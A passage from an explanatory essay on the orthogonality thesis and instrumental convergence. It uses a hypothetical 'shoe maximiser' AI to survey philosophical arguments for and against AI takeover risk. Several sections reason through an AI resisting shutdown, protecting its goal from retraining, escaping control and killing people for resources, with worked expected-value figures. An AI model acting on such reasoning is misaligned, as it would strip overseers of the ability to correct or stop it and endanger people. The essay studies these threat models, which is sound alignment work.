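The second premise requires that an AI would keep its goal as it became more intelligent, which is not part of the thesis. Armstrong says explicitly that he is discussing which agents can exist, not how they change. A highly intelligent shoe maximiser could be possible even if every less intelligent one would abandon its goal as it became more intelligent.

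### Reasoning about means and ends

The main argument for the thesis has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent is intelligent, in Bostrom's sense, if it is good at predicting what its actions will do and at finding actions that produce a given result.
2. These are questions of fact. The number of shoes a new factory would make doesn't depend on whether anyone ought to want them.
3. Facts alone don't rank outcomes as better or worse. For that, an agent also needs a final goal.
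4. An agent can therefore become better at answering questions of fact while its final goal stays the same.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the second premise by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty, and we wouldn't forget to eat in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way just as efficiently. He notes that this would be false if the agent needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that defect limited its intelligence.

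The third premise comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. You can see from the window that the sun is shining, but you also need something like "it's better to be warm" to conclude that you should go outside. Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, which many philosophers dispute. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for shoes could outweigh them, or an agent could become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

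The conclusion is only that better reasoning need not change an agent's goal. It may still usually do so. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, and what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason not to treat an animal's intelligence as separate from its values. It is less clear that the same is true of artificial minds. Even if it is, an AI whose learning depended on its need for shoes would still want shoes.

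The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, an AI that became very intelligent would probably pick up some moral abilities on the way. Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. He also notes that engineers can already train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including game scores that a system maximises by moving in circles indefinitely. But he leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce an AI able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, so Railton's suggestion could still be true of the AIs that matter most.

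### Why an agent would keep its goal

In the 2003 paper that introduced his paperclip example, Bostrom argued that an agent would not normally choose to change its top goal. An agent judges every option by the goal it has at the time, and changing its goal is one of those options. Suppose that the shoe maximiser considers rewriting itself to care about human welfare instead. With invented figures, it compares

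expected shoes if it keeps its goal = 10¹⁵

expected shoes if it changes its goal = 10¹¹

and keeps its goal. The rewritten AI would have been glad of the change, but the AI making the decision gives no weight to that.

Bostrom originally offered this argument as reassurance, because it implies that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately stop being friendly. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and foresees that he would kill them if he took it. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom added that keeping the same goal may be more important for software than surviving. If an AI can copy itself, shutting down one copy does little to hinder shoe production, as long as another copy still has the goal of making shoes.

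The argument has exceptions. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions a more mundane case, in which an agent deletes part of its utility function because storing it uses more resources than it is worth. Neither agent makes the change because it has realised that its goal is silly.

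Bostrom conceded in 2003 that the argument need not apply to people. We have competing drives, desires and ideals that change with our state, and we often can't tell what our top goal is or whether we have one. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to end up loving the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Bostrom thought the argument would apply to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal, and saw this as a good reason to build one that way.

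Developers do not write a top goal into today's leading AI systems. An AI with several competing desires might change some of them for the sake of others, as people do, but people would not necessarily like the result. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals would be stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that these might not include human-friendly goals.

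Training also changes an AI's goals whether or not the AI would choose that. At most, the argument shows that the AI has a reason to resist, which it can act on only if it understands what training will do and can influence it. The argument therefore applies better the closer an AI comes to having one settled goal. The shoe maximiser has one by definition, so its refusal to change depends partly on the single-mindedness that critics find unrealistic.

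### Whether learning a goal would lead to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepts much of what Bostrom says about goals but argues that it makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom thinks. He begins by pointing out that the goal of maximising paperclips is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because the AI has already turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. It is also unclear whether a shoe is still a shoe when there are no feet left to wear it. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

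It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. An agent whose goal is to make shoes can learn that leather is a poor means by checking whether using it leads to more shoes. But if the agent corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal, and if it has no standard, it has changed its goal without learning anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The agent adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together, and any of them can be revised. His example is Dickens's Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money and seems to be better for it.

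Coherence alone doesn't make an agent ethical. Petersen acknowledges that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. His argument therefore also relies on a claim about personal identity, that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she hardly counts as one person.

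Software can split and copy itself, so a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shared its goal. Petersen argues that it would view its past in the same way and see itself as continuing the plans of its designers, who wanted shoes that people could wear. It would also see no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's, so it would try to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thinks that trying to do this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

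The hardest step to accept is that an intelligent AI would judge its goal by what its designers intended. Many children know a good deal about what their parents wanted for them and want something else without being incoherent. An AI could likewise know what its designers intended without treating it as a standard for its own goal.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims all to be true. For example, six independent claims, each with a probability of 82 per cent, would all be true about 30 per cent of the time. He also admits that the argument might not apply to a simple goal. If engineers specified the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the AI might have nothing left to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". Making one exact molecular shape could be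 such a goal, so the argument is least reassuring about the squiggle version of the thought experiment.

### Whether moral facts would motivate an AI

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that covering the world in shoes is wrong, just as it might discover a new law of physics. For this to stop the superintelligence, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the moral facts, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. Häggström calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

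Häggström doubts that intelligence would correct a worthless goal, but admits that if it did, much of his own case would fail. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI which did so would never really have been a paperclip maximiser, since its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible.

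Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

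Bostrom replies that an agent could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty a mind needs to fully grasp moral facts. A moral realist could call such an agent irrational, but it would be just as powerful.

Dung replies that there seem to be amoralists, people who can discuss ethics expertly and are completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because the amoralist doesn't fully have the concept of wrongness. They could say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung notes is "not comforting".

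This answers internalism well if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. But it doesn't rule out Railton's kind of claim, that a mind could not in practice become so capable without coming to care about morality. We might eventually settle that claim by experiment, but not by defining "moral judgement".

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There may also be a middle case, where it could settle in any of a handful of places, some much better for people than others. Developers would then need to start the AI with a goal close to one of the good ones.

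### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the argument for existential risk from AI uses the orthogonality thesis. The argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one already has. If the word changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion doesn't follow.

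Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both claims are about general intelligence, the AI can reflect on its goals, as people do. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the AI becomes dangerous. A program that plays the board game Go has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to think about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to claim that an AI could think this but could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

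Häggström replies that the AI can have both thoughts, but it needs a reason to act on them. If "better" means "leads to more wins", an AI that cares only about winning will correctly conclude that nothing is better than winning. If "better" means something else, such as "produces more pleasure and less suffering", the AI can agree that sparing people is better and still not care. Dung similarly distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having a motive to change it. The AI has a use for the thought about being turned off because that thought helps it win.

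This reply answers the charge of invalidity. "Intelligence" can mean general ability throughout, including skill at moral reasoning. The orthogonality thesis then means that even this ability doesn't determine what an agent finally wants. That is a stronger claim than the one about planning, and it needs the goal-preservation argument to support it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the thesis differently, by separating intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. But Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, so the distinction doesn't answer Müller and Cannon by itself.

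They are also right that the only general intelligences we know of do revise their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. More plausibly, Dung also answers that humans and AIs are very different, and that intelligence might be independent of final goals in AIs even if it isn't in us.

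### The shoe maximiser reads moral philosophy

Suppose the shoe maximiser became far more intelligent than any person and read all of moral philosophy. Both sides can agree that it would understand the books and could write excellent ones. An essay on ethics from the maximiser therefore wouldn't settle whether intelligence would correct its goal.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if philosophers argued with a shoe-maximising AI about its goal, it would go back to making shoes, with a better idea of which arguments people find persuasive. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it chooses actions only by how many shoes they would produce.

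Petersen thinks the outcome depends on how exact the AI's idea of a shoe is. If the idea is vague, the AI would ask what its makers wanted shoes for and conclude that a shoe nobody can wear hardly counts as one. It would start to take the wearers' goals into account, and then everyone else's. If the AI already has an exact specification, it might carry on as before.

A realist who accepts the whole Tall Order would expect the AI to stop the production lines once it found the true moral theory, because it couldn't know the theory without being motivated to follow it. But people might be no safer, because, as Häggström points out, if the true theory were that only pleasure has value, the AI would have reason to replace human beings with something that produced more pleasure.

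Müller and Cannon would expect a shoe-maximising AI to ask whether shoes were worth the trouble and possibly to change its goal, though they don't claim that it must. If it couldn't ask, they would doubt that it was intelligent enough to escape human control.

An AI that came out of training with a strong desire for shoes and several weaker desires, such as to win approval or keep its promises, would be harder to predict. Philosophical reflection could strengthen one desire at the expense of another. The AI might come to care less about shoes, or less about its promises, and we couldn't tell which just from knowing how intelligent it is.

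## Why an indifferent AI might harm people

A shoe maximiser that had read all of moral philosophy and still wanted only shoes would be harmless if it stayed in its factory and used the leather its owners bought. The thought experiment's third premise is that it would instead take things people need in order to make more shoes. The usual argument for this premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate.

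### Means that serve almost any goal

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this argument, although some adults at Omohundro's lectures had stood up and screamed at the speaker.

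Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He wrote that some aims are convergent because achieving them would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro had called these aims "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an urge. For example, most people have a reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want in life, because not filing leads to trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it.

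The shoe maximiser would want energy and materials because every shoe takes both. It would want to keep running so that it could go on making shoes. Bostrom notes that this reason applies to any agent whose goal extends some way into the future, even one that places no value on its own survival. The shoe maximiser would also want to keep its goal unchanged, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that last point in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. An agent that stops wanting shoes, and then stops making them, hasn't neglected the means to any goal it still has. They may be right about what counts as irrational. But a shoe maximiser that compares in advance what would happen if it kept or dropped its goal will still choose the future with more shoes.

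### A shutdown decision

Suppose the shoe company decides to switch its AI off. If the AI complies, it will finish its current order of 100,000 shoes and make no more. If it resists, it has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and making a billion shoes. Otherwise the company stops it immediately and it makes none. The expected numbers of shoes are

complying: 100,000

resisting: 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000.

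The AI resists, although it will almost certainly fail. With these figures, it would resist at any chance of success above 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the AI cares about the harm its resistance would do to people, and counts that harm as equal to the loss of D shoes whether or not it succeeds. Resisting is then worth 10,000,000 − D, so the AI complies if

10,000,000 − D < 100,000, or D > 9,900,000.

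An AI with a D of five million cares somewhat about people but still resists. The concern needed to stop it from resisting also grows with what it could gain. If success meant a trillion shoes instead of a billion, D would have to be almost ten billion.

For an indifferent AI, D is zero, so any gain is enough reason to resist. If complying yielded 9,999,999 shoes, it would still resist to get one more.

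Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a more general version of this result in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an AI moves resources between them to maximise their total value by its own standards. If c is the most value the AI could lose from any change to the region where people live, it will use that region's resources whenever doing so lets it gain more than c elsewhere. For a completely indifferent AI, c is zero, so any gain elsewhere is enough.

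Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this plausible but unsurprising. As an analogy, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He also points out that the theorem gives no reason to expect c to be small. If designers could choose how much weight the AI gives to the human region, they would presumably make it large, and the AI would then move resources there. The theorem shows what indifference leads to, but the case for expecting it has to come from the earlier arguments about training.

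### Why the AI might not leave people alone

The online post *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people and other sentient life. In it, Soares rejects the suggestion that such an AI, once it had escaped human control, might leave people and the Earth alone and mine asteroids for its shoes.

Soares begins with the energy stored in living things. The sun has far more energy, but the AI can use both. It has a reason to burn the forests as long as they contain more energy than it takes to collect it. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A slightly faster start could matter a great deal to an AI planning to settle other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying them out of reach.

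The AI could also kill people without touching them. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Human armies might be no threat to the shoe maximiser, but a second AI that maximised handbags would compete with it for leather. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than monitoring them all for signs of a new AI project.

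People are much more capable than cows, but we haven't killed them all. Soares says this is because we can't yet turn the material in a cow into anything more useful to us than a cow. Horses are a less comforting example, because their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around, and an indifferent AI would not enjoy having people around.

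These arguments are convincing if the AI gives people no weight at all and is so powerful that it can harm them with almost no risk or use of resources. If killing people were risky or took many resources, an indifferent AI would have to weigh that against the extra shoes, as it did in the shutdown decision.

### The cost of sparing people

In the first reply to Soares's post, Paul Christiano said he thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. His main objection was that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that this would increase its resources by only one part in a billion, or even one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is very little compared with the time and space available to it.

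A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend much more than this on many things, including preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well. If an AI had even a tiny preference for human survival, that could outweigh what it would gain by killing us, though a tiny preference for our deaths could also be decisive.

Suppose that the shoe maximiser could make 10³⁰ shoes if it used everything within reach, and that sparing humanity would mean making 10²¹ fewer, a billionth of the total. If it valued human survival as much as 10²² shoes, it would spare us, even though 10²² is only a hundred-millionth of the shoes it could make. If it placed no value on our survival, it would not give up even one shoe to spare us.

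Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all, so the two arguments are compatible. He and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling people, but that it might then replace us with an improved imitation. Christiano thinks that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

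Christiano's own reasons for expecting deaths have less to do with indifference. AIs at war with one another might have to seize resources quickly, because a delay of a few days could lose a war, even if it hardly matters to a whole civilisation. A relatively weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, because it couldn't take over safely otherwise. An AI might also want something that happened to be bad for us, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He thinks all of these are more likely than an AI killing us for our resources because it doesn't care.

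Another commenter disputed Soares's point about rival AIs. The commenter thought a powerful AI could prevent anyone from building a competitor by assigning several superintelligent guards to every person. These guards would not need much more energy than the person does. A weaker AI would lack the resources to do this, so the danger may be greatest while people can still resist.

The shoe maximiser is indifferent by definition, so Soares's conclusion fits it well. Christiano's argument applies more to an AI that training left with a jumble of preferences, because some of those preferences might concern people.

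### Whether people would be worth trading with

An indifferent AI might also spare people because they are useful to it, just as a shoe company can pay its leather suppliers without loving them. Soares accepts that an AI might trade with us for a while, but expects it to stop once it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, but people own the zinc it needs. If they can credibly punish theft, the AI does better by buying the zinc than by stealing it, so it obeys the law. Thompson then weakens the human position in stages. In the version he considers bleakest, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one opportunity to deal with people.

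People still have one advantage, because the AI can't steal goods they haven't made yet. They first decide whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on, and the AI then steals, trades or leaves them alone. The payoffs below are invented, but their ranking follows Thompson's assumptions, with leather in place of zinc.

| What people produce | AI steals | AI trades | AI leaves them alone |
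|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus of leather | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Only enough to live on | 10 | 80, but later | 50 |

If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it. They can foresee this, so they produce only enough to live on. There is now little to steal, and the AI does better by leaving people alone or by paying them in advance for leather that they will make afterwards. If β is the value to the AI of a unit of benefit after the delay, compared with the same benefit now, it pays in advance when

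80β ≥ 50, or β ≥ 0.625.

An AI that is patient enough pays for goods that don't exist yet, even though it would steal them if they already did. People deliver the leather they promised because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

The result depends on several assumptions. People must keep to their threat, with nobody giving in and producing early. The AI must have no way to force them to work, and it must gain more from human production than from ignoring people. Thompson defends a similar assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than we can, its computing power might be worth more in other work, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to us.

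The most questionable assumption is that an AI which doesn't trade with people or rob them will ignore them. This leaves out the possibility that it kills them for their land. Comparative advantage can explain why the AI would rather buy leather from people than make it, if people are already there. It doesn't show that keeping people alive is the best use of the farmland and water they need. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but people kept far fewer of them because their work no longer justified the cost of feeding them.

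Thompson also considers an AI with no rivals that expects to deal with people indefinitely. It might tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. Suppose it could steal 100 units now and 10 in each later period, or collect a tax of 40 in every period. It would choose the tax if it valued each period at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a patient AI would also have more reason to invest in machines that could eventually replace the people it taxes.

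None of this guarantees people a pleasant life. Thompson acknowledges that the AI might enslave them, and argues only that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves if this made them more productive. His model gives good reasons to doubt that indifference must lead to extinction while people produce something the AI wants, but those reasons are weakest if the AI can manage without them.

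### Power and randomly chosen goals

Shoes are a convenient example because making them takes materials and the AI always aims to make more. A wider argument about AI has to cover other goals that training might produce. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes this wider argument without assuming that an AI maximises a utility function. He considers systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He argues that such systems would, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, because it would help them achieve their objectives.

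Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical result along these lines in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function sets its reward in each. Roughly, the power of a position is the best result the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one of them gets 1/2 on average. With a choice of two it gets 2/3, and with a choice of three it gets 3/4.

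Suppose that shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on gives the agent a choice of three others. The rewards for the four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the highest reward is in a state that the agent can reach only by staying on, so the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most ways of rearranging any set of rewards favour keeping options open.

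The theorem has important limits. The paper gives a small example in which the move that leads to more power isn't more likely to be the best one: going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity. He also objects that counting all possible reward functions doesn't tell us much about the ones designers would choose. The theorem also doesn't predict what a trained system would come to want, since it concerns the best policy for a given reward function.

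In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more basic objection. He distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent with several goals may not pursue power even if it would help with some of them. An AI might have a single goal that it can fully achieve, such as delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

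Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random. These desires can be about its own actions as well as their results. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, might dislike interrupting its work to take people's atoms apart. Under his assumptions, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two actions.

When the AI has more than two options, or faces a series of choices, he does find some biases. The AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain result will be very good according to some desires and very bad according to others, while the value of an action with a hundred possible results will usually average out somewhere in the middle. The best option is therefore more often one with a predictable result. In many simple decisions, the AI is also more likely to keep its desires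 than to change them, as Bostrom predicted.

Gallow's third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose the AI sees ten prizes one at a time and can take only one. The first prize has only a 1 in 10 chance of being its favourite, so the AI will probably wait. The same bias can favour risking its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires is more likely to play.

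He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. In the same way, an AI might be unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

Gallow's argument does not show that people would be safe from the shoe maximiser, because its desire for ever more shoes is not random. But it does show that we can't predict dangerous behaviour if we know nothing about an AI's goals. We would need to know something about the goals that training tends to produce.

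Christian Tarsney's 2025 paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives more support to the original claim. Tarsney also considers agents with random goals, but his agents care only about final outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

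Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which leads to roughly the same result as its destruction, or do something else.

But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

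| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. We can't tell which position an agent will find more useful without knowing something about what it wants.

The problem matters less if an AI has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can almost certainly bring about its favourite, whatever that is. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to find such a chance attractive, unless the attempt would mean giving up a great deal or their prospects are already excellent without it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little help in predicting what AIs will do in a world of many competing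 powers, where seizing control is dangerous and likely to fail.

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. People would not defer to a shoe maximiser over the use of their farmland, so it could gain control of the land only by taking it from them.

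## Whether it matters that the AI has only one goal

People could often gain by taking things from others, but they mostly don't, because they care about other things too. The shoe maximiser cares only about shoes. Many critics object that no realistic AI would be so single-minded. This objection combines three claims.

1. **Real agents have many goals.** A person wants money, friends, sleep and a clear conscience, and an AI trained on many kinds of task would probably want more than one thing too.
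2. **Real agents stop at enough.** Someone who needs shoes buys a pair or two and goes home.
3. **Real agents are inconsistent.** They want one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, and often act on neither.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. An AI might want a hundred things and pursue them all consistently and without limit, so evidence that AIs have many goals doesn't show that they would ever stop wanting more shoes. Each claim therefore needs its own answer, starting with the number of goals.

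### Wanting money without robbing banks

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might compromise on these values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain.

He thinks that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to conflate three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

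Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence when he defines instrumental convergence. Thorstad objects that Goal Realization, a claim about goals, doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, a claim about agents, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to justify. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing.

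A shoe maximiser takes both steps automatically, since it has nothing to weigh against more shoes. A realistic AI would take them only if its goals were badly wrong, and Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI gives some forms of human disempowerment much less weight than it should. In rapid swamping, it may give disempowerment considerable weight, but it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

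In the shutdown example, the AI counted the harm to people as equal to the loss of D shoes. If D is only one million for the disempowerment of humanity, the AI gives that harm too little weight. An AI with a D of 10²⁰ seems much more considerate, but if it could make 10³⁰ shoes by taking over, the shoes would far outweigh the harm in its calculation.

Thorstad expects many AIs to be slightly misaligned, but he doubts that training would produce either of these extremes. He points out that no known example of misgeneralisation is nearly as extreme. This is only modestly reassuring, because the agents in those examples, such as the one that collected too many keys, had no opportunity to disempower anyone.

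### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky thinks that people who call the paperclip maximiser monomaniacal have misunderstood why it has only one goal. In a post that was circulating by March 2025, he argued that a superintelligence which wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things of that kind, would produce the same results as one that wanted only paperclips. With one goal, it is simply easier to explain how the AI compares its options. If the AI wanted several products, its utility might be

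2 × shoes + 3 × handbags + 1,000 × giant clocks + …

and the explanation would be longer without being any different. In his view, all that matters is that no term in the sum stands for a future full of conscious beings who enjoy their lives and care about one another.

He also imagines a creature that cares only about sorting specks of dust into heaps with a prime number of specks. People would seem monomaniacal to this creature. They care about music, football, their children and many other things, but none of their goals involves prime heaps, and the creature couldn't persuade them to care about prime heaps.

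Having many goals would not by itself make an AI safe. A bank robber who wants money, yachts and champagne has no more reason to hold back than one who wants only money. But Thorstad's reasons for not robbing banks are goals that concern other people. He and Yudkowsky could agree that the number of goals is unimportant in itself and still disagree about how likely an AI is to have goals of that kind.

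Yudkowsky puts the chance at practically zero. He compares it with the chance that monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare, which is no better in any useful sense with a hundred attempts than with one. If each goal has a probability p of being about people in the right way, and the goals are independent, the chance that at least one of n goals is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a billion, a hundred goals raise the chance to only one in ten million, but if p is 5 per cent, they raise it to more than 99 per cent. This calculation assumes the goals are independent, which goals from the same training wouldn't be, but it shows how much Yudkowsky's reply depends on p being tiny.

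Language models learn from text written by people, which is one reason to think that p is larger. Yudkowsky answers that monkeys typing letters in the combinations common in English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but they would still never do it.

Training, unlike typing monkeys, doesn't assign goals at random. Thorstad makes a similar point about upbringing in his discussion of the theorem by Turner and colleagues. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap these numbers, or add blackmail and murder to the options, and most ways of rearranging the values would then favour a crime. But we can infer very little from this about how easily he could have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random. The agent that learned to collect keys acquired a goal that was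 wrong but closely related to the intended one, which is very unlike what a random process would produce.

### How an AI would divide its resources

Suppose training gives an AI some concern for people as well as a desire for shoes. How much people get then depends on how the value of each goal rises with r, the resources the AI gives to it. In the examples below, the AI has 10,000 units of resources to divide. All the figures are invented.

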